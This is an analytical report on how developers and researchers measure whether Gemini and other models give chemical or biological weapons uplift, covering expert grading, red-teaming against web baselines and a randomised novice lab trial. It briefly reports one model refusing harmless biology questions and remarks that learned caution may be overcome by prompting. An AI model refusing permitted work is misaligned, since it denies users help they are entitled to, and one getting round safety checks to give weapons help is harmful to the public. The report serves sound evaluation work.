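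Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro's answers in all domains were generally accurate but offered little beyond what is on the web. They consistently lacked the detail that attackers with low to medium resources would need. The uplift was mostly time saved, and Google judged it too small to add expected harm at a severe scale.

3 Pro appeared to do worse than its predecessor, Deep Think. Some of Deep Think's answers were potentially actionable, while 3 Pro's consistently lacked the detail to act on. A real decline seems unlikely, since 3 Pro had improved on the tests of general laboratory biology. More likely, the standard changed. Between the two models, Google rewrote the threshold around expected harm. It also went from comparing the answers with those of earlier models to comparing them with what was already on the web. A model can improve greatly on its predecessor and still write nothing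 that a patient person couldn't find online. The questions or the graders may also have changed. Google publishes no scores for this test, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model.

### Accurate answers that fail the user

Suppose a beginner asks for a sponge cake recipe and the model replies with 20 instructions and quantities. Nineteen are right, but the oven temperature is given as 230°C instead of 180°C. A grader who marks each item separately would give the recipe 95% for accuracy, and would also rate it highly for completeness and actionability because it leaves nothing out and is easy to follow. But the beginner's cake would be burnt on the outside and raw in the middle. An experienced baker would have noticed the wrong temperature, but would also have needed the recipe less.

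Many cakes can also fail even when average accuracy is high. If a model gets each of the 20 items right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 36% of its recipes will have no mistakes (0.95²⁰). Some mistakes hardly matter, such as a little too much vanilla, so more than 36% of the cakes may be edible. To estimate how many, a grader has to know which items the cake depends on. Google's attention to bottlenecks is therefore a strength of its method, because an average would give the vanilla and the oven temperature equal weight.

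A multiple-choice test could miss the mistake, because the same model might recognise 180°C among four options and get full marks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, note that multiple-choice scores may correlate poorly with open-ended ones. They also note that a language model may be able to make up for limited knowledge in written answers by writing well.

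An answer can also fail by being vague. "Bake in a moderate oven until done" contains no errors, but only an experienced baker could work from it. This is close to what Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro, whose answers were accurate but short on detail. Vagueness also makes actionability hard to grade, because experts have to imagine reading the answer without their own knowledge. They may fill in missing steps without noticing and overrate the answer, or they may underrate a beginner's ability to look up what is missing.

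In all these cases, the expert grades a text, but what happens next depends on the person using it. After burning the first cake, the beginner might give up or might turn the oven down and try again, and a grade for the recipe doesn't show which. Open-ended questions are better for finding faults in a model's answers than for measuring how much those faults would hinder someone.

### Whether the graders agree

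Two specialists can read the same answer and disagree about whether a beginner could use it. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report how well their graders agree, using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two experts read the same 100 answers and each calls 10 of them actionable. They both pick the same 4 and agree that 84 others are not actionable, so they agree on 88 of the 100 answers. But if each had picked 10 answers at random, they would have agreed about 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

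In this example, at least one expert considered 16 answers actionable, and both considered 4 of those actionable. The model's rate of actionable answers is 16% or 4%, depending on how the developer settles disagreements. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a majority vote can hide a legitimate dissent. This matters more than usual in a test for dangerous help, because the dissenter may be the only grader who has done the procedure and knows that the answer would work.

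They also ask developers to state how many graders there were, what qualifications they had, how many of them read each answer, what the rubric (the marking instructions) contained, and whether the grading was blind. Blinding matters for the trend that Google reported from 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro, because graders who know that an answer comes from the newest model may expect it to be better and mark it higher.

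Google publishes neither a rubric nor a measure of agreement for its open-ended questions. A full rubric for a dangerous question would contain the right answer, so Google has a good reason to withhold some material. But McCaslin and colleagues would accept a shortened or redacted rubric, and a measure of agreement, such as a kappa of 0.8, wouldn't help an attacker. Ho and Berg doubt that avoiding hazardous information fully explains how little developers disclose about such tests. Reed and colleagues found gaps in OpenAI's reporting too. In describing the company's own long-form biological questions, its o3 report at least partly met only 8 of the standard's 22 applicable criteria.

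RAND, an American research organisation, says expert grading is so slow and expensive that it limits how widely developers can test their models. Using another language model to grade the answers would be cheaper, but RAND reports that existing methods are biased and can produce grades that differ from experts' judgement, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields.

### An independent test with harmless questions

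In *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, Richter (2026), a researcher outside Google, first put 73 harmless, open-ended questions to Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 21 of them to Meta's Muse Spark. The questions used beginners' language and covered science and engineering subjects from food science to astronomy. None asked for numbers, but Richter chose them so that a good answer would normally include some, such as times, temperatures or volumes. He then counted the numbers in each answer.

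Among the three models given every question, Gemini had the highest count on 78% of the 73 questions (about 57). Its answers averaged 3,400 characters, compared with 2,000 for ChatGPT and 1,700 for Claude. More than half of ChatGPT's answers had no countable numbers in their text, though Richter thought the accompanying pictures were often correct. Claude refused three questions about storing protein samples and growing ordinary bacteria. Muse Spark averaged 5,000 characters and had a higher count than Gemini on 13 of the 21 questions it was given.

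Richter counted the figures in each answer but did not score whether they were right. The sponge cake recipe would score the same for 230°C as for 180°C. It would score double if it also gave the temperature in Fahrenheit, because he counted unit conversions and repeated values separately. This method also favours long answers, and Gemini's were twice as long as Claude's. Richter treated a count of zero as a sign of excessive safety filtering, but a short answer in plain words can be a reasonable reply to a beginner who hasn't asked for figures. He was the study's only author and reported no check by a second grader. Muse Spark's results come from too few questions for a firm ranking.

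Richter preferred Gemini for scientific detail, whereas Google's experts found that its answers lacked detail. Both can be true because an answer can be more detailed than a competitor's and still omit what an attacker needs. If Richter's counts are a fair guide, Gemini 3 Pro doesn't write tersely about science in general, so the missing detail in Google's tests would have some other cause, such as gaps in the model's knowledge of those subjects or caution learned in training. Gaps in knowledge would be more reassuring, since a user may be able to overcome the caution through prompting.

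## Expert red-teaming against a web-search baseline

In expert red-teaming, specialists play an attacker and try to get help from the model. They then judge how much its answers would have helped the attacker, compared with searching the web.

### How an exercise works

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google used detailed scenarios that experts designed and split into stages. Each stage had a short summary of what the internet alone provides. The experts then questioned the model on behalf of a specified actor and tried to get help that went beyond the summary. Google chose its scenarios using public literature, case studies, expert surveys and the judgement of its own specialists. It also estimated the harm each could cause, but called the estimates highly uncertain because there is little historical data.

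As a harmless example, suppose the scenario is building a small sailing boat and crossing a bay in it, and the actor is a beginner with a garage and $2,000. The stages are choosing a design, getting the materials, building the hull and making the crossing. The web summary for the hull might note that free videos are easy to find but give conflicting advice on sealing the joints. A red-teamer would ask the model about joints, describe a leak, and keep asking until the answers stopped improving. The red-teamer would record no uplift for that stage if the model only repeated the videos' advice, but some uplift if it worked out which advice applied to this boat.

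The result depends heavily on the summary of what a web search finds. If the summary leaves out information the specified actor would find, the model looks more helpful than it is. The model looks less helpful than it is if an expert writes the summary and includes sources a beginner would never have found. Google doesn't say who writes its summaries or how long they search. Still, a written baseline gives all the experts the same thing to compare the model with.

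### The Deep Think panel

In mid-2025, Google assembled 8 internal and 7 external experts to red-team Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. It picked scenarios where its regular tests and the model's performance had shown early signs of a problem. The experts covered every part of the path to harm and judged each by what a low-resourced actor would need to carry out an attack.

Google then surveyed the experts on how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time the attacker would save. The experts differed on how likely an attack was to succeed in the first place, but they estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the path. Their assessment was a main reason for the alert on Deep Think.

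Google published no figures from the survey. It withheld the details of its threat models to prevent misuse, but an attacker would have learned very little from an average such as "1.5 times as likely" with no scenario attached.

Choosing scenarios that already looked worrying is a good way to find danger, but it means the panel's answer applies to some of the areas where the model is most helpful. Uplift in a typical scenario could be much smaller.

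### Gemini 3 Pro in four domains

In November 2025, Google described its red-teaming results in much milder terms, reporting that Gemini 3 Pro offered "minimal uplift" over the web-search baseline to actors with low to medium resources in all four domains.

In biology, chemistry and the radiological domain, the model mainly saved time by quickly gathering public information. Its answers there lacked actionable detail, correct sequences of steps, or step-by-step instructions. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable, but contained little that wasn't already on the web.

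Google doesn't say how much time the model saved, though saving six months on a year-long project might matter much more than saving an afternoon. For Deep Think, time saved was one of the two things the survey covered. For 3 Pro, Google treated time savings as compatible with minimal uplift, which fits the newer threshold based on expected harm. As with the open-ended questions, the change of threshold may explain part of the drop from "substantial" to "minimal".

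### How far to trust the experts

A panel of 15 is too small to give a precise estimate. If 10 of the 15 had reported substantial uplift, the share among all comparable experts could be between 38% and 88% (at 95% confidence), even if Google had drawn the panel at random. Some scenarios may also have received fewer than 15 informed opinions, since a nuclear engineer may know little about viruses. Google doesn't report how it divided the work, or whether its own staff and the outside experts agreed.

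Experts' estimates of the harm a model adds depend heavily on the baseline they assume. Suppose two experts agree that a model doubles an attacker's chance of success, but one starts from 0.2% and the other from 2%. The first thinks the model adds 0.2 percentage points and the second thinks it adds 2, so their estimates of the additional expected harm differ by a factor of ten.

Gaps of nearly that size do occur. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), two kinds of specialist rated attack plans that non-experts had written with a model's help. Scientists gave the biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while specialists in terrorism and security gave them 19.6%. Both groups averaged 21% for the radiological plans. A panel's answer can therefore depend on which specialists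 are invited, at least in biology.

Red-teamers, like graders of written answers, have to judge how much the model would help a beginner, but they also ask the questions. An expert knows what to ask and notices when an answer is wrong, so they may get more out of the model than a beginner would. But a red-teamer has limited time, while a determined beginner might have months. The first difference can make the test overstate the help a beginner would get, the second can make it understate that help, and nobody knows which error is larger.

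In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) wanted to estimate how likely a general user would be to accept a model's answer instead of trying again or looking elsewhere. But their rating scale asked experts how likely they themselves would be to accept it. The average rating was 81 out of 100, which is weak evidence of how a beginner would respond.

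### A chain of four stages

The Deep Think panel found substantial uplift in "some parts" of the path, which raises the question of what help with one part does for the whole. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model a staged attack as a product of probabilities:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Each p is the chance that someone who has passed all the earlier stages also passes this one. Anterola and colleagues use this formula for cyber attacks. They found the evidence on biological risk too limited to support a numerical threshold, so the figures below are invented and describe the boat.

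| | Design | Materials | Hull | Crossing | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web only | 50% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Model doubles the design stage | 100% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Model doubles the crossing stage | 50% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Model improves every stage by a fifth | 60% | 48% | 24% | 12% | 0.83% |
| Model makes the first three stages certain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

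Doubling the chance of passing any one stage doubles the overall chance of success. Help with an easy stage therefore has some value even when a harder stage is the bottleneck, unless the actor has no chance of passing the harder stage.

The bottleneck limits how much a model can help. The design stage starts at 50%, so a model can at most double it, while the crossing stage could in principle improve tenfold. If a model made the first three stages certain, 90% of beginners would still fail at the last, but the overall chance of success would rise 25 times, from 0.4% to 10%, without any help with the bottleneck.

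If the chance of success at each of four stages rises by a fifth, for example from 10% to 12% or from 20% to 24%, each gain looks minimal, but the overall chance of success slightly more than doubles. An expert who checks one stage at a time could miss this, so experts who find minimal uplift at each stage also need to estimate the uplift across all the stages combined.

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages can also exaggerate uplift. Suppose 1,000 beginners try to build the boat using only the web, and 500 get past the design stage, 200 get the materials, 40 finish the hull and 4 cross the bay. With a model's help, all 1,000 get past the design stage. If the extra 500 are as capable as the others, 8 people will cross. But perhaps they struggled with the design because they have no aptitude for boatbuilding, and none of them can build a hull. Then still only 4 will cross. The formula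 still holds, but the later probabilities have fallen because less capable people are now reaching those stages. An expert who estimates the uplift at one stage and leaves the other figures alone will miss this drop.

Time savings, by contrast, depend heavily on which stage the model speeds up, because the durations of the stages add up. If the four stages take 1, 2, 6 and 3 months, halving the design stage saves two weeks out of a year, while halving the hull stage saves three months.

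### Two published methods

Gupta et al. and Ackerman et al. each describe a more formal way to run such an exercise. Their methods aren't independent, since three people co-wrote both papers and the research firm Nemesys Insights had staff on both.

Gupta and colleagues, who include researchers at Amazon, had non-experts play the attackers and kept the specialists as graders, so experts didn't have to pretend to be beginners, at least while the plans were being written. The 527 participants had little or no training in the relevant science. One group planned an attack using web search, another had a pre-release model from the start, and a third planned with web search on one day and revised its plans with the model on another.

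The 67 graders didn't know which plans had involved the model. At least two technical specialists and two security specialists read each plan, and another specialist joined when scores were far apart. For each stage, the graders had to assume that the earlier stages had succeeded, as the multiplication formula requires. They also gave each plan a separate overall rating.

Before the study, Gupta and colleagues defined material uplift as a gain on at least one measure that was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and amounted to at least 10% of the scale. The gain also had to appear both in plans written from scratch with the model and in plans revised with it. The graders separately judged whether the model's instruction was as good as an expert's.

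| Domain | Model's instruction rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological ratings are almost identical, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift over web search. A panel that looked only at the model's output would have had no reason to treat the two domains differently. This strongly supports using an explicit baseline, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction alone isn't enough to identify a model that gives uplift. They think ordinary red-teaming is useful for showing that a dangerous capability exists, but not for establishing how much a model helps non-experts in general.

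However, their own rule requires uplift both in writing a plan from scratch and in improving an existing one, so it could pass a model that helps a great deal with only one. An attacker who starts from scratch can benefit from a model even if it wouldn't have improved an existing plan. Gupta and colleagues report that the two kinds of uplift moved in opposite directions in at least one domain. The revision test is also hard to interpret. The people who revised their plans had an extra four-hour session, and no group revised without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from the additional time. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades remain predictions.

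Ackerman and colleagues wrote 1,010 prompts about bacterial weapons and built in the web baseline by keeping only prompts that people couldn't easily answer with ordinary search tools. Instead of using mock attackers, they put the prompts to an unnamed open-source model and had 15 experts grade 942 of its answers. This is much cheaper than full red-teaming, but the baseline depends on the quality of the original searches and goes out of date as search engines improve.

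The answers averaged 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy and 4.8 for completeness, but only 1.6 out of 5 for novelty. Ackerman and colleagues set two thresholds on the ten-point scales, 6 for a cautious developer and 8 for a more tolerant one. 10% of the answers reached the cautious threshold on all three of accuracy, completeness and potential for harm, and 1% reached the tolerant threshold on all three. A looser test counted answers that were either potentially harmful or both accurate and complete, but its results are hard to use because they are inconsistent. At the cautious threshold, the figure is 48% overall but between 76% and 94% in each individual category.

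The gap between 10% and 1% shows why developers should set the criteria before grading. A developer that picked a threshold after seeing the grades could describe the same model as giving dangerous help in one answer out of ten or one out of a hundred. Google followed half of this advice by using a written web baseline for Gemini 3 Pro. Its published accounts of the red-teaming don't include the other half, a rule fixed in advance for how much uplift is more than "minimal".

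### Does public information count as uplift?

Google based its assessment of the nuclear answers on their lack of new information. Companies often respond similarly when outsiders find alarming answers, but many biosecurity specialists don't accept this argument.

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists shared with the newspaper. One anonymous scientist asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, for a virus protocol and received an 8,000-word answer. The scientist thought the answer was not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, shared Gemini conversations that included a ranking of threats to livestock.

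Google replied that its biology experts had reviewed Esvelt's conversations with an earlier Gemini model and found the information publicly available and not harmful. It added that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests, including the one for the virus protocol. OpenAI and Anthropic also denied that the conversations gave anyone enough detail to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act.

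These replies argue both that the answers lack detail and that the information is already public. The argument about detail is much stronger. An answer that leaves out what an attacker needs doesn't help much, wherever the information came from. But a model may still give uplift using public information, because a particular person may find far less by searching than the web contains. If advice on sealing a hull is scattered over forty forums and half of it is wrong, a beginner may give up after a weekend. A model that finds the correct advice and puts it in order has helped that beginner.

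The reasons Ackerman and colleagues gave for keeping their prompts also show that low novelty is weak evidence of low uplift. They kept some prompts because the information might not be on the web at all. They kept others because the answer required analysis, would have taken hours to assemble, or came back wrong from an ordinary search. In these cases, a searcher would struggle even if the information were entirely public.

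A model can also suggest things a user wouldn't have known to search for. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist hired by an AI company to test its chatbot, told The New York Times that it answered "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". A web summary written stage by stage covers only what the scenario's author thought of, so a red-teamer has to notice the model's additional suggestions and judge separately whether the actor would have thought of them alone.

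The conversations don't establish uplift either, because experts asked the questions and nobody gave the same task to a comparable person with only a search engine. The newspaper showed the conversations to seven specialists, whose reactions depended partly on the kind of attacker they had in mind. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine their plans. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could build a virus, which he compared to taking apart a Swiss watch and reassembling it, but he worried about experienced people using AI. Google's threshold can also cover highly trained people, so a red-team exercise that cast only beginners as attackers would miss the people who worried both men.

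## Laboratory trials and other studies with human participants

Experts who grade or red-team a model have to guess what a beginner would do with its help. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly split beginners into two groups, give only one group the model, and have both attempt the work. The difference between the groups' success rates directly measures uplift, at least for those people and those tasks.

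Random assignment spreads the keener or more scientific participants roughly evenly between the groups. If people could choose whether to use a chatbot, these participants might be more likely to choose it, and they would have done better even without it. Signature Science (2026), a company that designs such tests, quotes a paper led by RAND that calls the tests human uplift studies and defines them as studies that "measure AI effects on human performance relative to a status quo".

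A trial's success rate also depends on what the volunteers do after the model answers. They may misread good advice, believe bad advice, drop the sample or give up. A trial still differs from an attack because the volunteers do harmless work in a laboratory that somebody else has equipped.

### The trial Google cited

In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google drew on preliminary results from a trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which the Frontier Model Forum co-funded and coordinated. The trial compared novices who had language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. Google gave no figures from the trial. It said it was interested because model evaluations are "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", especially where tacit knowledge is involved, and that it was also investing in laboratory trials.

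This is almost certainly the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of them work at Active Site, a research nonprofit. One of the trial's authors wrote in a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Active Site used to be called Panoplia Laboratories. The funder, the comparison and the Gemini models also match, and the trial's planning documents are on Panoplia's website.

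### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Half studied biological subjects. Participants were randomly assigned, 76 to the internet group and 77 to the model group, which could use the internet and any model from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. The developers' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) were off, consistent with a threshold that Google defines for a model without safeguards.

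All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries for the internet group, which made it close to the baseline in Google's policy. Four of the 76 people in that group later admitted to occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

The participants attempted five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three "core" tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus used in laboratory research. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a later exercise in measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA.

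Participants received only safety training. They were given a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The people judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the model group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The table gives the results for each task, some from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

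| Task | Internet only | With models | Assumed beforehand (internet / models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | not given |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 53% / 58% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 58.5% / 85.5% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 42% / 63% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | not given |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 18.8% / 40.4% |

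The planners' estimate of how many people would grow cells using only the internet was nearly right. They greatly overestimated success on the other two core tasks, and the low success rates made the main comparison much less informative than intended.

### What the trial could detect

Nine people completed the core tasks. If two more people in the model group had done so, that group's success rate would have been higher than the internet group's (7.8% versus 6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's is 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

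A trial's power is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. The standard approximation for comparing two success rates is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where n is the number of people in each group and p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with the model. For 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for an improvement, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.842.

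With 76 people in each group and a baseline of 6.6%, p₂ is about 20%. Hong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable when successes are rare but also stricter, and allowing for that raises p₂ to about 22%. Neither figure comes from their paper. By this calculation, models would have had to more than triple novices' success rate for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

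Before the trial, the researchers calculated that 75 people per group would give 90% power to distinguish success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%; the formula gives 72. Afterwards, they recalculated using the internet group's actual results and found 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%, and 73% power to detect a tripling, which would raise it to about 17.5%. These figures are slightly more favourable than the ones above, but they also imply 80% power for roughly a threefold increase.

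A near-doubling in the chance of success would matter a great deal to an estimate of expected harm, but this trial had a nearly two-in-three chance of missing it. Detecting a true doubling with 80% power would take around 250 people per group by the same formula. The main result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect, such as a rise to 40%, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

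### Signs of a smaller benefit

The cell-growing task gave the clearest hint that models helped. The 14-point gap between the groups' success rates just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but the model group succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the model group and 63% of the other group succeeded, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025).

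The second comparison is less trustworthy than the first because it excludes participants who dropped out, possibly for different reasons in the two groups. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that a result on one of them was due to chance.

The researchers then divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the model group for 21 of them. These results aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has already completed the five before it, so a group that starts well will tend to lead for several steps in a row. In a statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that the model group really progressed further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

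Hong and colleagues also fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks, accounting for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the model) from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

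The figure of 1.42 is for one task. Cubing it for a project with three tasks would give 2.9, but the statistical model's estimate for the core sequence was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. People who succeed at one task tend to succeed at others. Multiplying the internet group's success rates on the three core tasks gives 1.2% (0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12), but 6.6% of the group completed all three. Virus production was open only to people who had already grown cells, and some people were probably good at everything. An expert who estimates the chance of success at each stage of a real attack separately and multiplies the results could easily make the same mistake.

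A few people can also gain a lot without it showing in the average. Hong and colleagues looked for such groups based on earlier biology experience, reasoning ability and familiarity with language models, and found none. But they could check this only for growing cells, where enough people had succeeded, and even there the numbers were small.

### The wrong advice

Participants in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. They became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model.

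One explanation is tacit knowledge, since a beginner may learn more about handling cells from watching someone do it than from reading even accurate instructions. Another is that the models gave wrong instructions. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

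SecureBio and RAND tried to separate these explanations by reviewing the participants' transcripts and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrated on the DNA assembly task, where participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a method for joining them before doing any hands-on work. A model can help with those choices entirely in text.

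Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials and only 12 of those completed the task. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what the 60 had used in their final attempt and found that 29 had a plan that could have worked. Another 27 had combined the wrong pieces, and 4 had the right pieces but the wrong method. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 requests as correct, which suggested that 44 people had known what to do but failed in the lab work. But many people had requested several pieces, including the right ones.

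So 31 people started the lab work with an unworkable plan, and 17 had a workable plan but still didn't succeed. Counting only people with workable plans raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task, which is 32% of the group and twice the share that did.

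This is probably too generous, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Participants could also cause a bad plan by asking a confusing question or ignoring a good answer, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models performed much worse on badly written prompts than 2026 models do.

Bad advice doesn't seem to have left the model group worse off than people who searched the web, since 18% of the internet group completed the same task. Hong and colleagues had noticed that the model group requested its first materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones.

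### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

The transcript analysis weakens the argument that novices failed mainly because text can't teach manual skill. Manual skill may still have been a barrier, because more than half of the people with a workable plan failed or ran out of time.

Tacit knowledge also covers skills that differ widely in difficulty. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, distinguish know-how that people could write down but usually don't, muscle memory, and knowledge spread across a team, but they care more about how long each skill takes to learn. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, while learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They think biosecurity specialists treat all of these skills as one barrier and therefore rely too heavily on attackers'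 inexperience.

The trial partly supports them. Growing cells involves skills that people usually learn from a mentor, such as avoiding contamination and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. More than half of the internet group succeeded without a teacher. Hong and colleagues say this was much higher than they had expected, although it was close to the 53% they had assumed in their planning.

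Jia and colleagues also point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that even high-school students quickly become competent in a laboratory. This is weaker evidence about a lone attacker, since students have teachers and working equipment. Participants in the trial had the equipment but no teacher, and fewer than 7% completed the core tasks. Learning one skill from videos appears to be much easier than completing a whole sequence of tasks.

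Limited time may explain some of the failures. The trial's 39 four-hour sessions total 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and participants were not allowed to study at home. Outside the trial, a determined person could spend a year on the tasks, but would also have to find materials and somewhere to work, which Hong and colleagues did not include.

### Novices, experts and models on the same test

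Scale Labs, the research division of the American firm Scale AI, published a study in February 2026 that measured uplift without a laboratory. It worked with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley to give novices difficult biological questions on a computer. Novices with language models consistently outperformed those who could only search the internet, and beat trained experts on several benchmarks.

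One of these benchmarks was SecureBio's virology test. Hindustan Times reports that novices with models scored 28%, experts averaged 22%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The experts' average comes from an earlier SecureBio study, so the novices' 6-point lead is based on results from two studies.

The gap between the novices and the models is more surprising. A novice who copied the answers of a model scoring 55% would have scored almost double what the novices did. If the models that scored 55% to 61% were released after the novices took the test, that may explain part of the gap. Otherwise, people must have lost much of what the models could offer by asking poor questions, leaving out details from the images, or overruling correct answers.

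Google's text-based tests measure what a model can do when an examiner gives it a complete, well-written question, but an attacker has to work out the question first. In the laboratory, 40% of participants in the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped show what had gone wrong.

It isn't clear that using the models more would have helped. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and took this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But their estimate was too imprecise to settle the question, because heavier users could have had anything from 0.71 to 2.73 times the odds of success. People who are stuck may also ask more questions, which would hide any benefit.

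If novices currently fail to use much of a model's ability, uplift could grow even if the model doesn't improve. People may get better at prompting, and developers may build tools that request a photograph from the user or check a plan before anyone acts on it. A trial measures the combined effect of the model and its users' skill at the time, so its result can become outdated if either changes.

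### What the results mean for later Gemini models

The trial's result surprised the people who had tried to predict it. In a companion survey, specialists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks. METR reports that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk because of the result.

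The same forecasters did not expect laboratory uplift to carry over fully outside the laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely, which would still be a very serious increase in risk.

Participants could move freely between three companies' models, so the trial measured the combined help available from them in mid-2025, not the effect of Gemini alone. The result is moderately reassuring about Gemini 2.5 Pro, since participants showed no large gain even with a choice of models and no safety filters. But the trial covered only novices and only biology, and Google's threshold is wider.

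The reassurance is weaker for Gemini 3 Pro, which had improved on the Cloning Scenarios benchmark. Poor planning of cloning work had held back many participants in the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, which suggests that a new trial could find more uplift on cloning. Better planning would help less with problems that arise during lab work, and Gemini 3 Pro had shown no clear gain on the virology test's troubleshooting questions.

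Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Active Site intends to repeat its study, and thinks the method could also be used to test people with more training, such as PhD students, and other practical skills, such as chemical synthesis. According to the METR post, the first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The post describes skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money, since LAB-Bench cost more, an estimated $2.9 million.

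The post also reports that developers launched four new frontier models during the trial. A company that releases a model days or weeks after finishing it can't wait for an eight-week study. The author therefore proposes a trial about every six months, covering several companies' models at once, with benchmarks for each new model in between. The trials would help show whether benchmark scores predict anything about real work. Some models would be in public use for months before a trial could reveal a problem, which the author thinks may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten its safeguards. A company can't tighten them once it has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.

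## Which version of the model is tested, and under what conditions

A test result applies to one version of a model, running under particular conditions. Testers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability. It matters most when the result is reassuring, because a Gemini model that fails to give dangerous help might have given it with better prompts, a search tool or fewer safety restrictions.

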